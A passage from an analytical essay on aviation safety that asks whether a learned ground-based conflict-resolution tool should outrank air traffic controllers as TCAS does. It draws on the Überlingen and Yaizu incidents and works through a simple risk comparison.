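For ordinary conflicts, the strongest arrangement combines the first and fourth designs, so that the air traffic controller decides and the tool adapts and checks his order. Data link could add some of the protection of a single channel while keeping the radio. Only the second design deals with a person who does not act, so it is the one worth considering for conflicts that nobody has noticed.

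### Whether the TCAS precedence rule carries over

After Überlingen, ICAO decided that pilots must follow a TCAS resolution advisory even when it contradicts an air traffic controller. The same rule may not suit a learned tool on the ground, even one that has performed well in tests, because the TCAS rule depends on three conditions that such a tool meets only in part.

First, TCAS coordinates its advice between the aircraft. The two units select opposite directions before the crews act, so each crew can assume that the other has a compatible order. A ground tool that plans for both aircraft could do this even better, because a single program chooses both paths. It is weaker at the edge of its airspace. In the Swiss case of 2011, one crew was talking to Zurich and the other to Geneva, and two centres with separate tools could send incompatible orders in the same way. A ground tool is also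 not coordinated with TCAS, which may issue an RA that contradicts the tool's order as readily as one that contradicts a person's.

TCAS also has a narrow, last-resort task. It chooses among a few vertical manoeuvres in the last half-minute or so, usually after other means of separation have failed. A contrary instruction at that moment is likely to be late or based on outdated information. The learned ground tool most clearly lacks such a narrow, last-resort task. It has to choose among aircraft, levels, headings, speeds and distances, often minutes ahead. When an air traffic controller disagrees with it then, nothing has yet failed, and both solutions may be safe.

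A simple comparison shows why it matters. For a given set of disagreements, let:

- *h* be the share in which only the air traffic controller's solution would fail;
- *t* be the share in which only the tool's solution would fail;
- *c* be the share in which overriding an order already given creates a new conflict.

Giving the tool precedence reduces losses of separation only if:

h > t + c

Suppose that in 1,000 disagreements the air traffic controller alone is wrong in 20 and the tool alone is wrong in 10. Suppose also that overriding the controller creates 15 new conflicts, because crews have already begun to carry out the controller's instructions. Giving the tool precedence then leads to 25 losses of separation, while giving the controller precedence leads to 20. Tool precedence is less safe in this example even though the tool is wrong half as often. Acceptance experiments do not supply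 these proportions, because all the advice in Westin's main experiment was safe.

The last condition is that everybody knows the rule. ICAO's rule applies to crews of every airline, and pilots train for it, but the Premier's crew still abandoned their RA when a controller urgently told them to descend. No comparable rule exists for learned ground tools.

This gap may be the easiest to close. If all orders reach the cockpit through the same channel, crews do not need to know whether a person or a program chose them. Staff at the centres concerned would have to follow the rule, and they are fewer and easier to train than the world's pilots. But if the controller could still speak to crews by radio, crews would need to know what to do when a spoken instruction contradicted a text message.

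Another advantage of TCAS is that it does not use the air traffic controller's radar or manually entered levels. A ground tool probably uses both, so the same bad data can mislead the tool and the controller it is supposed to correct.

#### The best case for tool precedence

The argument for giving a tool precedence is strongest when the air traffic controller does not respond. The Zurich controller overlooked the conflict until 43 seconds before the collision. A tool that instructed the Tupolev to descend to FL 350 103 seconds before the collision could have preserved the required separation, and with 1,000 feet between the aircraft, TCAS would probably not have issued an RA. The tool would not have contradicted the controller, who had not yet given an instruction about the conflict.

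This suggests a narrow authority, closer to that of TCAS than to that of a planner. The tool could act only if:

- separation will be lost unless somebody acts, and the air traffic controller has neither given an instruction nor responded to a clear warning;
- the solution is one simple manoeuvre that remains safe without any later instruction;
- a separate source, such as the level selected by each crew, confirms the data;
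- enough time remains for the manoeuvre to take effect before TCAS chooses a direction;
- neighbouring centres receive the order, and the air traffic controller sees at once that it has gone out.

This could be easier to defend if the learned part proposed the manoeuvre and a separate, simpler program with fixed rules blocked any manoeuvre that failed the conditions. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network* (2022) applies STPA to a related arrangement, in which a separate layer limits a neural network. Analysts would still have to examine the limiting layer, since it could block a manoeuvre that was needed.

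Under these conditions the tool mostly gives advice where there would otherwise be none, and it seldom has to overrule anyone. The case for letting it contradict an instruction is weaker. At Yaizu, a tool might have detected that the trainee had sent the wrong aircraft down, but by then the crew had heard the order. A second order from the ground could have corrected the mistake, or it could have arrived at the same time as the RA and given the crew a third instruction to weigh. Stopping the first order before it reached the crew would have been much safer. That requires checking the air traffic controller's instructions before they are transmitted, whatever rule decides which instruction takes precedence.

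The technical work at Zurich that night switched off the visual alert and left the radar system unable to match targets to flight plans automatically. Even in the best case, a learned adviser that depended on those functions would probably have been unavailable too. If the air traffic controller had been relying on it to catch conflicts he missed, and his screen had not shown that it was off, he would have been in the same position as he was with the alert.
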